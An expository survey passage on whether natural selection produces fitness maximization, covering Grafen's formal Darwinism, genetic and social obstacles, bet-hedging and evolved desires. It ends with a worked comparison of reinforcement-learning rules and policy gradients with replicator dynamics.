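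Links 1 and 4 describe populations that selection can no longer change, while links 2 and 3 describe populations that it is changing or could still change. None of the four shows that a population will reach the optimum, a point Grafen made in 2008. In 2014, *Biology and Philosophy* published an overview of the project with a set of commentaries, several of which discuss this gap.

A field biologist who assumes that animals maximize fitness also assumes that enough variants arise and that genetics doesn't stop the best one from taking over. Okasha and Paternotte (2014) observe in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links* that the links support neither of these two assumptions. If no mutation can make the plant flower in week 2, that option drops out of $X$ and week 3 becomes the optimum. The links would still hold even if genetic obstacles were everywhere and animals were badly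 designed.

Grafen had called the awkward genetic cases exceptional and suggested that some links hold only trivially in them, because the "if" part is false. Okasha and Paternotte reply that this happens in every population. Either all individuals are optimal, all are equally suboptimal, or some do better than others, so in any population exactly one of the first three links has a true "if" part. They think the success of research that assumes fitness maximization is a better reason to believe in it than the links are.

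Birch adds that a population can have no scope or potential for selection without being at a stable equilibrium, and vice versa. If the best phenotype requires two different versions of a gene, a population in which everyone has both is optimal, but after random mating only about half the offspring have both. Gene frequencies can also stabilize while some individuals remain fitter than others. Such a population still has scope for selection under Grafen's definition, because the definition counts genes that nobody carries.

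To sort out what a theorem might show, Birch distinguishes four senses of fitness maximization.

| | At a stable equilibrium | While the population is changing |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness | The average is at a maximum | Selection reliably raises the average |
| Individual fitness | Every individual has the best available phenotype | Selection reliably moves the population towards that state |

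Fisher's theorem seemed to support the top right-hand claim, and Grafen's links come closest to supporting those in the bottom row, but Birch concludes that neither implies any of the four claims. The links do imply that, with fair inheritance and no mutation, a population has neither scope nor potential for selection exactly when everyone has the best available phenotype. We can also tell from the links which genes are spreading now, but not whether these changes add up to progress or form a cycle.

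Grafen nevertheless saw in the project "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximisation". In *A commentary on "The Formal Darwinism Project"* (2014), Orzack objects that no theory can establish how common optimal traits are in nature without data. This is hard to dispute, since the links put no limit on how often genetics keeps traits from being optimal. In his reply, *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), Grafen admits that he somewhat oversold the project, including on whether it covers all design in organisms. He leaves open whether an optimization program is the right way to represent design, but emphatically rejects every charge of substantive technical error.

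### Organisms that affect each other

The most technical of those charges concerns social behaviour. Grafen's proposed maximand for this case is William Hamilton's inclusive fitness. It is an individual's effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, with the effect on each relative multiplied by their relatedness $R$, which is ½ for full siblings. Grafen argued in 2006 that the links hold for inclusive fitness as long as the effects of different individuals are additive.

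Lehmann and Rousset accept his result for organisms that don't interact, and think it gives models such as Charnov's patch model a more detailed justification. But they note that social effects often multiply. In one of their examples, an individual sacrifices itself with probability $z_i$, and if it survives, its neighbour's tendency to sacrifice, $z_n$, helps it reproduce. Its expected number of offspring is proportional to

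$$(1-z_i)(1+a z_n).$$

Biologists look here for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone follows it. In this example it is

$$z^* = \frac{aR-1}{a(1+R)},$$

at least against slightly different alternatives. With $a = 4$ and siblings as neighbours, $z^*$ is 1/6. An individual would have most offspring of its own at $z_i = 0$, and the whole population would have most if everyone chose 3/8. Something does peak at 1/6, namely $(1-z)(1+az)^R$, but it doesn't count anybody's offspring. One can say that the animals behave as if they were maximizing it, though Lehmann and Rousset doubt that this helps anyone understand them. When effects add instead, the quantity is simply $-c(z) + R\,b(z)$, the cost to the individual set against the benefit to its neighbour, weighted by relatedness.

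Lehmann and Rousset also suspect that Grafen's test for potential gives the wrong answer among relatives. He changes one individual's behaviour and asks whether a gene that marks her would spread. If helping a sibling leaves her with 1 fewer offspring and the sibling with 3 more, then by this test helping can't spread. But a real gene for helping is also present in half her siblings, who help her in return, so each copy gains ½ × 3 − 1 = 0.5 on average. A population without helpers could therefore pass the test even though a gene for helping would invade it.

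They say they may not fully understand Grafen's claims, and he replied that their own results hold only under restrictive conditions. Paternotte thinks a neutral reader has little reason for optimism. Inclusive fitness may only approximate what individuals appear to maximize, or it may only indicate the direction of selection.

### What the links are good for

Okasha and Paternotte suggest using the links instead as axioms that any definition of fitness must satisfy. If two quantities both predict every possible gene's change in frequency through their covariance with that gene, their difference has zero covariance with everything, including itself. The difference therefore has zero variance and is the same for every individual, so the links fix the maximand up to an added constant. This is a real achievement, because biologists have long argued about what fitness means, and Grafen welcomed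 the suggestion. The result identifies the quantity an optimal organism would maximize, but it does not establish whether a given organism is optimal.

A later paper in the project, *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, extends the Price equation and Fisher's theorem to changing environments and to populations with different classes of individual. It proves no new links to optimization, but expresses hope that a more direct argument will be found.

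Birch recommends giving up the search for a principle that holds everywhere. A theorist could instead start from a particular optimization program and ask which mating patterns, mutation rates and social conditions would lead selection to solve it. A biologist who found a nearly optimal trait could then infer that the organism's ancestors had probably lived under similar conditions, and look for independent evidence of this.

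## When does natural selection fail to produce fitness-maximizing individuals?

The conditions Birch wants biologists to look for are easiest to see when selection fails, and the standard example is sickle-cell disease.

### Genes that don't breed true

Everyone inherits two copies of a gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The usual version is called A, but another, S, is also common in some populations. People with two copies of S have a serious disease, while people with one copy of each resist malaria better than people with two copies of A. Suppose that, where malaria is common, fitness is 0.9 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS.

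Let $q$ be the share of all copies that are S. If people mate at random, a copy of A is paired with S with probability $q$, so carriers of a copy of A have an average fitness of $0.9(1-q)+q$. Carriers of a copy of S average $(1-q)+0.2q$. The two are equal when $q$ is 1/9, or about 11 per cent. S spreads when it is rarer than that, because nearly all its copies are in healthy AS people, and declines when it is more common.

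| Type | Fitness | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.9 | 79% |
| AS | 1.0 | 20% |
| SS | 0.2 | 1% |

Selection therefore stops with only a fifth of people having the best type, AS. A population made up entirely of AS people would do better for one generation, but a quarter of their children would be SS and another quarter AA. Those children would have an average fitness of 0.78, compared with 0.91 in the population in the table, which is the highest average possible here under random mating. So selection has maximized average fitness, even though most individuals don't have the best type.

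With two genes, even average fitness can fall. Suppose each individual carries one copy of each gene, and AB has a fitness of 1, ab has 0.9, and the mixtures Ab and aB have 0.6. A population that is half AB and half ab has an average fitness of 0.95. AB individuals leave more offspring, so A and B both become more common. But suppose the genes are close enough on a chromosome that only a fifth of the offspring of an AB and an ab parent are mixtures. Then about a tenth of the next generation are mixtures, and average fitness drops to 0.92.

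Moran's 1964 model also had two genes. Moran proved that the points where a population stops changing do not in general correspond to peaks of average fitness, as Deakin (1973) notes in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*. The example above has a bad stopping point too. If AB starts out rare among ab individuals, nearly every AB parent has an ab mate and loses a fifth of its AB offspring to the mixtures. AB's 11 per cent advantage doesn't make up for this loss, so AB dies out.

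Peter Hammerstein answered such examples in 1996 by comparing an evolving population to a streetcar. It may make several temporary stops because of genetic constraints, but a mutation that gets around them can set it moving again. At the final stop, no such mutation could spread, and each individual does the best it can given what the others do. In the two-gene example, a rearranged chromosome that kept A and B together would let AB take over. For sickle-cell, a mutation might produce a chromosome carrying both A and S. If everyone who inherited that chromosome had a fitness of 1, it would at first become about 10 per cent more common each generation, and eventually everyone would be protected.

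Whether populations reach the final stop depends on how often the right mutations arise and how long conditions stay the same. Birch cites Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who obtained similar results and warned that the results hold only if selection on the trait doesn't change while the population slowly evolves. If a country gets rid of malaria, AS people lose their advantage over AA people and the final stop moves. Hammerstein's argument therefore gives much better reason to expect fitness maximization in an old trait under steady conditions, such as the width of the lenses in an insect's eye, than in resistance to a disease that comes and goes.

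### Hawks, doves and siblings

Interactions between animals can also be an obstacle. Suppose animals compete in pairs for food worth 4 units of fitness. A "hawk" fights until one side is injured, and the injured animal loses 10 units. A "dove" threatens but retreats if attacked, and two doves split the food. The table gives the average payoff to the animal on the left.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
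|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

If a share $p$ of the population are hawks, the average payoff is $2 - 5p^2$, which is highest when there are no hawks. But the first hawk among doves earns 4 while the doves earn 2, so hawks spread until they make up 40 per cent of the population. At that point hawks and doves earn the same, and the average has fallen from 2 to 1.2.

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy in 1973 to describe where such a process ends. Let $E(S,T)$ be the payoff for playing $S$ against $T$. Then $S$ is evolutionarily stable if every alternative $T$ satisfies

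$$E(S,S) > E(T,S), \quad\text{or}\quad E(S,S)=E(T,S)\ \text{ and }\ E(S,T)>E(T,T).$$

A rare mutant nearly always meets the common type, so whether it spreads usually depends on its payoff against that type. If it does as well against the common type as the common type does against itself, the outcome depends on the mutant's few meetings with other mutants. For example, suppose the common type plays hawk 40 per cent of the time. Every strategy, including itself, earns 1.2 against it. But against a mutant that plays hawk with probability $t$, the common type earns $5(t-0.4)^2$ more than the mutant earns against its own kind, so no mutant can invade.

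A defender of maximization can reply that each animal still does the best it can against the others. Birch counts this as the main attraction of applying the idea to individuals instead of averages. The reply works well for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the only best choice. It is less informative about hawks and doves, because when 40 per cent of the population are hawks, both choices have a payoff of 1.2 and an animal maximizes its payoff whatever it does. Selection determines the proportion of hawks but not how any one animal behaves.

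*When does evolution optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 2008) finds that selection can still optimize some other quantity, but only when the ecological feedback, meaning the way a population changes the conditions it lives in, is simple. For example, if animals affect each other only by using up one kind of food, the type that can survive on the least food eventually starves out the rest, so selection can be described as minimizing the food an animal needs. No single score of this sort ranks hawks and doves, because hawks do better than doves when hawks are rare and worse when they are common.

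The earlier example of helpful siblings follows Hamilton's rule, by which a gene for helping spreads if $rb > c$, where $c$ is the fitness the helper loses, $b$ the fitness the other animal gains and $r$ their relatedness. The same reasoning applies to genes for harming others. Lehmann and Rousset derive the conditions under which a selfish gene spreads while the population's average fecundity falls. If the gene gives its carrier one more offspring and a neighbour three fewer, it spreads whenever their relatedness is below a third, although each copy lowers the total by two. In extreme cases, this kind of selection can drive a population extinct.

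Hamilton's rule suggests that animals should behave as if maximizing their inclusive fitness. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, reach a different maximand by asking which preferences would survive if individuals chose their own actions without knowing each other's preferences. Let $\pi(x,y)$ be the payoff from doing $x$ when one's partner does $y$. In their model the stable type maximizes

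$$(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x).$$

The last term is what an individual would earn if her partner acted as she does. Alger and Weibull compare it to Kant's principle that we should act only on rules we could want everyone to follow. Its weight, $\kappa$, measures how much more often individuals of the same type meet than they would by chance. It is 0 for strangers who meet at random and ½ for siblings, because when a gene for a new behaviour is rare, a carrier's sibling has a 50 per cent chance of carrying it too.

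In the hawk-dove game, strangers of this type play hawk 40 per cent of the time and siblings 13 per cent, which raises the siblings' average payoff to 1.9. Altruists who valued a sibling's payoff at half their own would also settle at 13 per cent, so the two types behave identically in this game, but they can behave differently in others. Suppose two siblings earn 3 each if both hunt deer, 1 each if both gather berries and nothing if they do different things. An altruist whose sibling gathers will also gather, since hunting alone would leave both with nothing. Alger and Weibull's type will hunt, because half of 3 is more than 1. Selection also favours hunting here, since carriers of a rare gene for hunting earn 1.5 on average when everyone else earns 1.

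The general theorem is less secure than this example. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the theorem and shows how to repair it. It also shows that the result fails if pairs can randomize their choices or coordinate on doing different things. If they can randomize, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism.

Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, looked for a general maximand for animals that live in small groups and sometimes move between them. They tried the textbook version of inclusive fitness, which is an animal's own offspring plus those of its neighbours weighted by relatedness. This failed for groups of two with little movement. For some payoffs, animals maximizing it would not settle on the behaviour that no mutant can invade, and for others they would settle on a behaviour that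 mutants can invade.

A gene's success depends on how its copies cluster over many generations, and the behaviour itself can change that clustering, whereas the individual's goal covers a single generation. When selection is weak, behaviour hardly affects the clustering, and Lehmann and colleagues find a quantity that individuals appear to maximize. It combines an animal's own payoff, what the group would get if everyone in it acted the same way, and how far the animal gets ahead of its neighbours. So relatives can look like maximizers, but of a more unusual quantity than their number of descendants.

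### Seeds that wait

An individual can also seem to waste offspring when bad luck affects its whole population at once. Desert annuals grow, set seed and die within a season, but many of their seeds stay dormant in the soil even after good rain. Suppose half of all years are good, a germinating seed leaves 10 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and a dormant seed has a 90 per cent chance of surviving to the next year.

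| Share of seeds that germinate | Growth factor, good year | Growth factor, bad year | Average | Typical long-run factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.72 | 0.72 | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| 45% | 5.00 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 1.57 |
| 80% | 8.18 | 0.18 | 4.18 | 1.21 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A plant whose seeds all germinate has the most offspring on average, but its line ends in the first bad year. As with investors who reinvest everything, the winner in the long run is the type with the highest average logarithm of growth. If good years come with probability $p$, a germinating seed yields $Y$ in a good year and a dormant seed survives with probability $s$, the best share to germinate is

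$$g^* = p - \frac{(1-p)\,s}{Y-s},$$

which is 45 per cent here and 23 per cent if only three years in ten are good. Biologists call this bet-hedging, which means accepting fewer offspring on average in return for less variation from year to year. The seeds needn't differ genetically. The plant's genes can leave it to chance which ones germinate.

In a 2007 paper, the ecologist Lawrence Venable tested the hedging idea with 22 years of records on ten species of desert annuals. A smaller share of seeds germinated in species whose reproduction varied more between good and bad years. This pattern is predicted by hedging but not by maximizing average offspring, though the ten species can differ in other ways too.

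A dormant seed in the example leaves 0.9 seeds on average, while one that germinates leaves 5, so dormant seeds don't maximize their expected number of offspring. Grafen instead measures fitness relative to the population's average in each kind of year. When about 45 per cent of the seeds germinate, those averages are about 5 and 0.5. A germinating seed's fitness is then ½ × 10/5 = 1, and a dormant seed's is ½ × 0.9/5 + ½ × 0.9/0.5, which is also about 1. The seeds therefore maximize fitness, but only in a sense that depends on what all the other seeds are doing.

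*A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (Robson, 1996) shows how shared luck affects which attitudes to risk selection favours. For example, one type might always have 1.9 surviving offspring, while another takes a gamble that gives 1 or 3 with equal chances. If each individual's luck is independent, a large group of gamblers doubles every generation and outgrows the cautious type. If all the gamblers in a generation get the same outcome, because it depends on the weather, they typically multiply by only $\sqrt{1\times 3}\approx 1.73$ per generation, and the cautious type outgrows them. Selection therefore favours individuals who are more averse to a shared risk than to an independent one with the same odds.

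Such individuals violate the economists' standard theory of choice under risk, in which only the possible outcomes and their probabilities matter. Robson shows that they may even choose a gamble that looks plainly worse when only the individual's own prospects are counted. For example, the favoured type chooses a private gamble on 0.95 or 2.95 offspring over a shared gamble on 1 or 3, because a group taking the private gamble multiplies by 1.95.

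How far this applies depends on the kind of shared risk. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* distinguishes disasters that suddenly wipe out part of a population from swings in its birth and death rates. Swings in rates average out, so a population that grows at a rate of zero half the time and 20 per cent the other half ends up the same size as one that grows steadily at 10 per cent. Only disasters, such as a drought that kills every seedling, give individuals a reason to fear shared risk more than private risk.

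### Appetites and descendants

So far we have asked whether individuals behave like fitness maximizers, not what they want. People want many things besides descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why selection didn't simply make us want as many descendants as possible and leave us to work out how to get them.

They prove that this would be the best design for someone who understood perfectly how each action affects reproduction, but nobody has that understanding. Selection can easily strengthen a taste for carrots in small steps, keeping the changes that help, but it would take far longer to find a brain with built-in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health. A person can't learn such things by trial and error either, because births are too few and come too late. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*,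 adds that an inner measure of how well things are going lets an individual adapt quickly to circumstances its ancestors never met.

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent decides whether to eat something. Its chance of surviving to reproduce is $p$ if it eats and $q$ if it doesn't, and it has an impression of each. It cares about survival, but it also gets a direct pleasure $y$ from eating, measured on the same scale. So it eats whenever $y$ plus its impression of $p$ is greater than its impression of $q$. In one example, $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The true $q$ is always one third, but the agent's impression of it is a random number between 0 and 1.

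An agent that cares only about survival succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The best value of $y$, one third, raises this to 52.5 per cent by making the agent eat more often than its beliefs about survival would justify. The pleasure of eating partly corrects a mistake the agent can't correct by reasoning, but the agent still does worse than the 55.6 per cent it would manage with perfect information.

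The strength of a desire therefore reflects how badly our ancestors misjudged the value of its object when the decision was close, not how valuable the object was to them. For example, someone who enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate taste for courtship.

Samuelson and Swinkels use the same reasoning to explain temptation. A hunter may know a lot about the dangers of today's hunt but very little about the chance of a famine next year. His fitness is then higher if his own judgment decides whether he goes hunting, but a desire that grows stronger at the sight of food overrules that judgment when there is a steak in front of him. So giving in to the cashews on the table is not in itself evidence that our desires are out of date.

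Robson and Samuelson (2011) discuss the finding that people expect more satisfaction from their choices than they later feel, and argue that selection may have favoured this gap. Someone might not work for a promotion, and the status it brings, if they foresaw how quickly the pleasure would fade.

Evolved desires go wrong when the world changes so that following them no longer has the results it used to, which biologists call evolutionary mismatch. The taste for sweetness that led our ancestors to ripe fruit now leads many people to eat more sugar than is good for them. Contraception is a clearer example because it lets people satisfy the desire for sex without the births that made the desire useful. In many rich countries women now have fewer than two children on average, though most could feed more. If people were trying to maximize their descendants, many more men would donate sperm.

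One defence is that parents with small families invest more in each child and so end up with more descendants later. This may be true where an extra child puts the others at risk of starving. For it to hold in rich countries, people with two children would need to have more grandchildren or great-grandchildren than similar people with four.

A better defence is that reliable contraception is only a few generations old. Suppose that 1 per cent of people inherit a stronger desire for children and have 20 per cent more of them as a result. If nothing else changes, their descendants will make up half the population in about 25 generations, or roughly 700 years. Selection would then have brought behaviour closer to maximizing fitness again, but by strengthening another stand-in for fitness, since people can also satisfy a desire for children by adopting.

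## Is reinforcement learning the same process as selection?

Selection changes a population's tastes over many generations, but an individual can also change within its lifetime by repeating whatever worked. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for making computer programs do this. The program, or learner, tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts how likely it is to take each action next time. Its policy is the probability it gives each action in each situation. Nothing reproduces or dies, but for some learning rules these probabilities change on average exactly as the replicator equation describes.

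### Cross's rule

The economist John Cross proposed one such rule, a version of a theory of learning that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller had published in the 1950s. Suppose the learner takes action $i$ with probability $p_i$ and earns a reward $r_i$ between 0 and 1. As Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, write the rule, the probabilities then change by

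$$\Delta p_i = \alpha\, r_i\,(1-p_i), \qquad \Delta p_j = -\alpha\, r_i\, p_j \ \text{ for every other action } j.$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how strongly one reward affects the policy. The probability of the action just taken rises, and the probabilities of the other actions fall in proportion.

To find the average change in $p_i$, we add up what happens when the learner takes action $i$ and what happens when it takes something else:

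$$E[\Delta p_i] = p_i\,\alpha r_i(1-p_i) - \sum_{j\ne i} p_j\,\alpha r_j\,p_i = \alpha\,p_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

Here $\bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j$ is the learner's average reward. This is the replicator equation, with probabilities in place of population shares and reward in place of fitness.

Suppose action A gives a reward of 0.8 and action B a reward of 0.4, the step size is 0.1, and the learner starts by choosing each half the time. If it takes A, the probability of A rises from 50 to 54 per cent. If it takes B, the probability of A falls to 48 per cent. The average change is a gain of one percentage point, as the formula gives: $0.1 \times 0.5 \times (0.8-0.6) = 0.01$. Any reward, however small, makes the action taken more likely. A gains on average because its larger rewards raise its probability by more than B's rewards lower it. The learner never works out its average reward or compares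 the two actions, so the procedural claim is false of it.

A single learner's path is jagged because each round depends on which action it happened to take. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that the jaggedness disappears as the step size $\alpha$ goes to zero. The learner's path becomes almost certain to stay close to the path of the replicator equation over any fixed stretch of time, where time is the number of rounds multiplied by $\alpha$. In the example, the equation takes A from 50 to 90 per cent in about 55 rounds when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and in about 5,500 when it is 0.001, and the luck of individual rounds averages out over these thousands of smaller steps. The theorem also covers games, where $r_i$ is the action's average payoff against the other player's current strategy.

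The result depends on the details of the rule. In a working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin consider conditions under which the small-step limit combines the replicator process with a second effect, probability matching. Probability matching is a tendency to choose actions in proportion to how often they succeed instead of settling on the best one.

### Locking onto the wrong action

The theorem says nothing about unlimited time. In the replicator equation, A takes over from any starting probability above zero, but a real learner with a fixed step size can settle on B for good. Suppose it starts by choosing A only 1 per cent of the time. Each time it takes B, the probability of A shrinks by a factor of $1-0.4\alpha$, so the chance that it never tries A at all is

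$$\prod_{n=0}^{\infty}\left[1-0.01\,(1-0.4\alpha)^n\right].$$

The chance that the learner never tries A is 78 per cent with a step of 0.1 and 8 per cent with a step of 0.01. The overall risk of ending up with B is higher, since the learner may also try A a few times and then drift away from it. Similarly, a fitter mutant can die out by chance while it is rare.

Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, note that a learner with a constant step size can converge on any of the inferior actions in a simple choice. For a closely related rule, *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* proves that the probability of this failure goes to zero as the step size does. (A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers that pay off at different rates.) A small step size therefore makes the failure rare but slows learning.

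A learner can avoid the mistake altogether if its steps shrink as it gains experience. Ido Erev and Alvin Roth proposed a model that works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each action. The learner draws a ball, takes the matching action, and adds balls of that colour in proportion to the reward. As the urn fills, each reward changes the mixture less. Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and the learner then has an unlucky run of $n$ B draws. The chance of drawing A next is $1/(2+0.4n)$. These chances sum to infinity, so the run is certain to end. Under Cross's rule the corresponding chances shrink so fast that their sum is finite.

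Hopkins and Posch prove that in a simple choice, the urn learner converges on an inferior action with probability zero. They point out that statisticians had invented the same urn for clinical trials, where each colour stands for a treatment and every success adds a ball. In the long run, such a trial gives patients only the treatment with the highest success rate. Ianni (2012), in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibria through Reinforcement*, shows that in games the urn learner can follow the replicator equation forever with probability as close to one as we like, provided it has enough experience and is close to an equilibrium where each player would lose by switching actions.

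Shrinking the steps doesn't help if they start too large. In *How fast is the bandit?*, the step after $n$ rounds is roughly $C/n$. A larger $C$ makes learning faster, but above some limit the learner can again lock onto the wrong lever. That limit depends on the levers' success rates, which the learner doesn't know.

### Policy gradients

A learner that can see the reward every action would have produced can use multiplicative weights. This rule multiplies the probability of each action $i$ by $e^{\eta r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the action's reward and $\eta$ is a step size, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Population shares change by the same rule from one round to the next, with $e^{\eta r_i}$ as the factor by which type $i$ multiplies, so the rule matches selection exactly even when the steps are large. Bayesian updating also has this form, with hypotheses in place of actions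 and the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis in place of fitness.

Engineers who train neural networks on reward mostly use neither rule. They use policy gradients, which adjust the network's weights in whatever direction raises average reward fastest. In the simplest case there are no shared weights, just one adjustable score $y_i$ for each action. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

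$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}.$$

The gradient of average reward with respect to a score is $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$. This looks like the replicator equation, and Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, point out the parallel. But it describes how the scores change, whereas the replicator equation describes how the probabilities change. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, work out what happens to the probabilities:

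$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\Big[p_i(r_i-\bar r) - \sum_j p_j^2\,(r_j-\bar r)\Big].$$

There is an extra factor of $p_i$ inside the bracket. If only two actions are available, and the better one has probability $p$ and pays $d$ more than the other, the formula reduces to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2\,d,$$

while the replicator equation gives $p(1-p)\,d$. The gradient therefore moves at $2p(1-p)$ times the replicator's speed. That is half the speed when the actions are equally likely, and about one fiftieth when the better action has a probability of 1 per cent. The table uses the same payoffs as before, 0.8 and 0.4.

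| Starting probability of the better action | Gradient's speed relative to the replicator's | Time to reach 50%, replicator | Time to reach 50%, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 5.5 | 17 |
| 1% | 0.020 | 11.5 | 135 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 17.3 | 1,266 |

With three actions, the two processes can change an action's probability in opposite directions. Suppose the best action has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 per cent, a middling one has a reward of 0.6 and a probability of 70 per cent, and the worst has a reward of 0 and a probability of 29 per cent. The average reward is 0.43. Under the replicator equation, the best action's probability grows fastest, at 57 per cent per unit of time. Under the plain gradient, it shrinks at 4 per cent, because nearly all the gain in reward comes from replacing the worst action with the middling one. It falls to roughly 0.2 per cent before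 it recovers. Average reward rises throughout, so the first of the four claims is true of this learner, but the learner breaks the basic rule of selection that whatever does better than average gains share.

Researchers sometimes overlook the difference. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes policy gradient as reducing to replicator dynamics because the method subtracts the average reward. For a softmax policy, subtracting the average still leaves the extra factor.

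Hennes and colleagues make the action probabilities follow the replicator equation by changing one line of the algorithm. Instead of following the gradient all the way through the softmax, their learner adds $r_i-\bar r$ directly to each action's score. They call this neural replicator dynamics and show that it is equivalent to using a natural gradient for the softmax step, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the scores.

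A coin-matching game illustrates the benefit. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout. With multiplicative weights, regret stayed about constant however long the game was, but with the plain gradient it grew roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. Adding a third action that always loses made the plain gradient's regret grow in direct proportion to the number of rounds. This happened because the learner had made tails very unlikely by the time the opponent switched, and the plain gradient is slow to revive an unlikely action.

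The correction makes the updates vary a great deal when the learner sees only the reward for the action it took. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) show in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that the neural replicator learner must then divide each update by the probability of the action. If it takes an action once in a hundred rounds, the update for that action is multiplied by a hundred. In the plain gradient, the extra factor of $p_i$ cancels this division.

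### Learning with exploration

Many learners also receive a bonus for being unpredictable, so that they keep trying different actions. The usual measure of unpredictability is entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is zero if the learner always does the same thing. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, derive the resulting equation for an actor-critic learner, which estimates the value of its actions and adjusts its policy to match. For a single situation and a small step size it is, apart from a constant that sets the speed,

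$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i(r_i-\bar r) + \eta\,p_i\,(-\ln p_i - H),$$

where $\eta$ is now the size of the bonus. They call the first term selection and the second mutation, because the second makes rare actions more common. It differs from biological mutation in that it can't introduce an action whose probability is exactly zero.

When payoffs are fixed, this learner settles on choosing each action with probability proportional to $e^{r_i/\eta}$. With payoffs of 0.8 and 0.4, it takes the better action 98 per cent of the time if the bonus weight $\eta$ is 0.1, but only 73 per cent of the time if it is 0.4. The learner maximizes reward plus the entropy bonus, so an observer who assumed it maximized reward alone would count more than a quarter of its choices at the higher weight as mistakes.

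*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a similar equation for Q-learning, in which the learner estimates each action's value and favours actions with higher estimates. The match is exact only for a version of Q-learning that corrects for how often the learner takes each action. Ordinary Q-learning updates an action's estimate only after taking that action, so the estimates for actions it rarely takes change slowly.

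Zhang and colleagues also build learners that follow other evolutionary equations. Under one of these equations, an action that does better than average gains probability even if its current probability is zero, which can't happen under the replicator equation. The learner for this equation stores recent rewards and compares each action's average reward with the overall average. It can take up an abandoned action again, but only while the high rewards from that action are still in its memory.

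### Rock-paper-scissors

Because these learners match the replicator equation, results about selection also apply to them. If the payoffs are fixed, a replicator learner's average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards, just as average fitness does when each type's fitness is constant. In the first example, the variance is 0.04 when both actions are equally likely, so with a step of 0.1 the average reward rises by about 0.004 in the first round. The learner also ends up with the best action if it started with some chance of taking it and its steps are small enough that luck doesn't matter. The first two of the four claims therefore hold.

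They can fail when the payoffs depend on what other learners do. Two learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma both learn to defect, and their rewards fall, just as average fitness did in the evolving population. In rock-paper-scissors, the learners' strategies may never converge.

Suppose a replicator learner practises against an identical copy of itself, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rock earns the probability of scissors minus the probability of paper, so

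$$\frac{dp_R}{dt} = p_R\,(p_S-p_P),\qquad \frac{dp_P}{dt} = p_P\,(p_R-p_S),\qquad \frac{dp_S}{dt} = p_S\,(p_P-p_R).$$

If we divide each equation by its own probability and add the results, the right-hand sides cancel. The sum of the logarithms of the three probabilities is therefore constant, and so is their product. A learner that starts at 50 per cent rock and 25 per cent each of paper and scissors has a product of 1/32, so it can never reach the equilibrium of one third each, where the product is 1/27. Paper grows because rock is common, then scissors grows because paper is common, then rock grows because scissors is common. Each probability swings between 19 and 50 per cent forever.

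The process never raises the average reward, which stays at zero. The variance at the starting point is about 0.031, and selection alone would raise the average at that rate, as in Fisher's theorem. But the payoffs also change as the learner and its copy change, which lowers the average at exactly the same rate.

Over a complete cycle, the learner plays each action one third of the time on average. The logarithm of each probability returns to its starting value, so the probability's positive and negative growth rates must cancel over the cycle. *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2014) shows that such averages converge to equilibrium for a wide class of learning rules, in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss and the equilibrium uses every action. But Hennes and colleagues found that with the plain gradient, even the averages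 fail to converge to equilibrium in a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes.

A replicator learner also has low regret against any opponent. Piliouras, Rowland and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Φ-Regret Minimization in Games* that, over a long enough time, its average reward is at least about as high as any single action would have earned against the same sequence of opponents' moves. This guarantee is modest, since a learner meets it in rock-paper-scissors by earning nothing and in the Prisoner's Dilemma by always defecting. Piliouras and colleagues also note that the learner's moment-to-moment behaviour can be chaotic, so that a tiny difference in the starting probabilities eventually leads to a completely different path.

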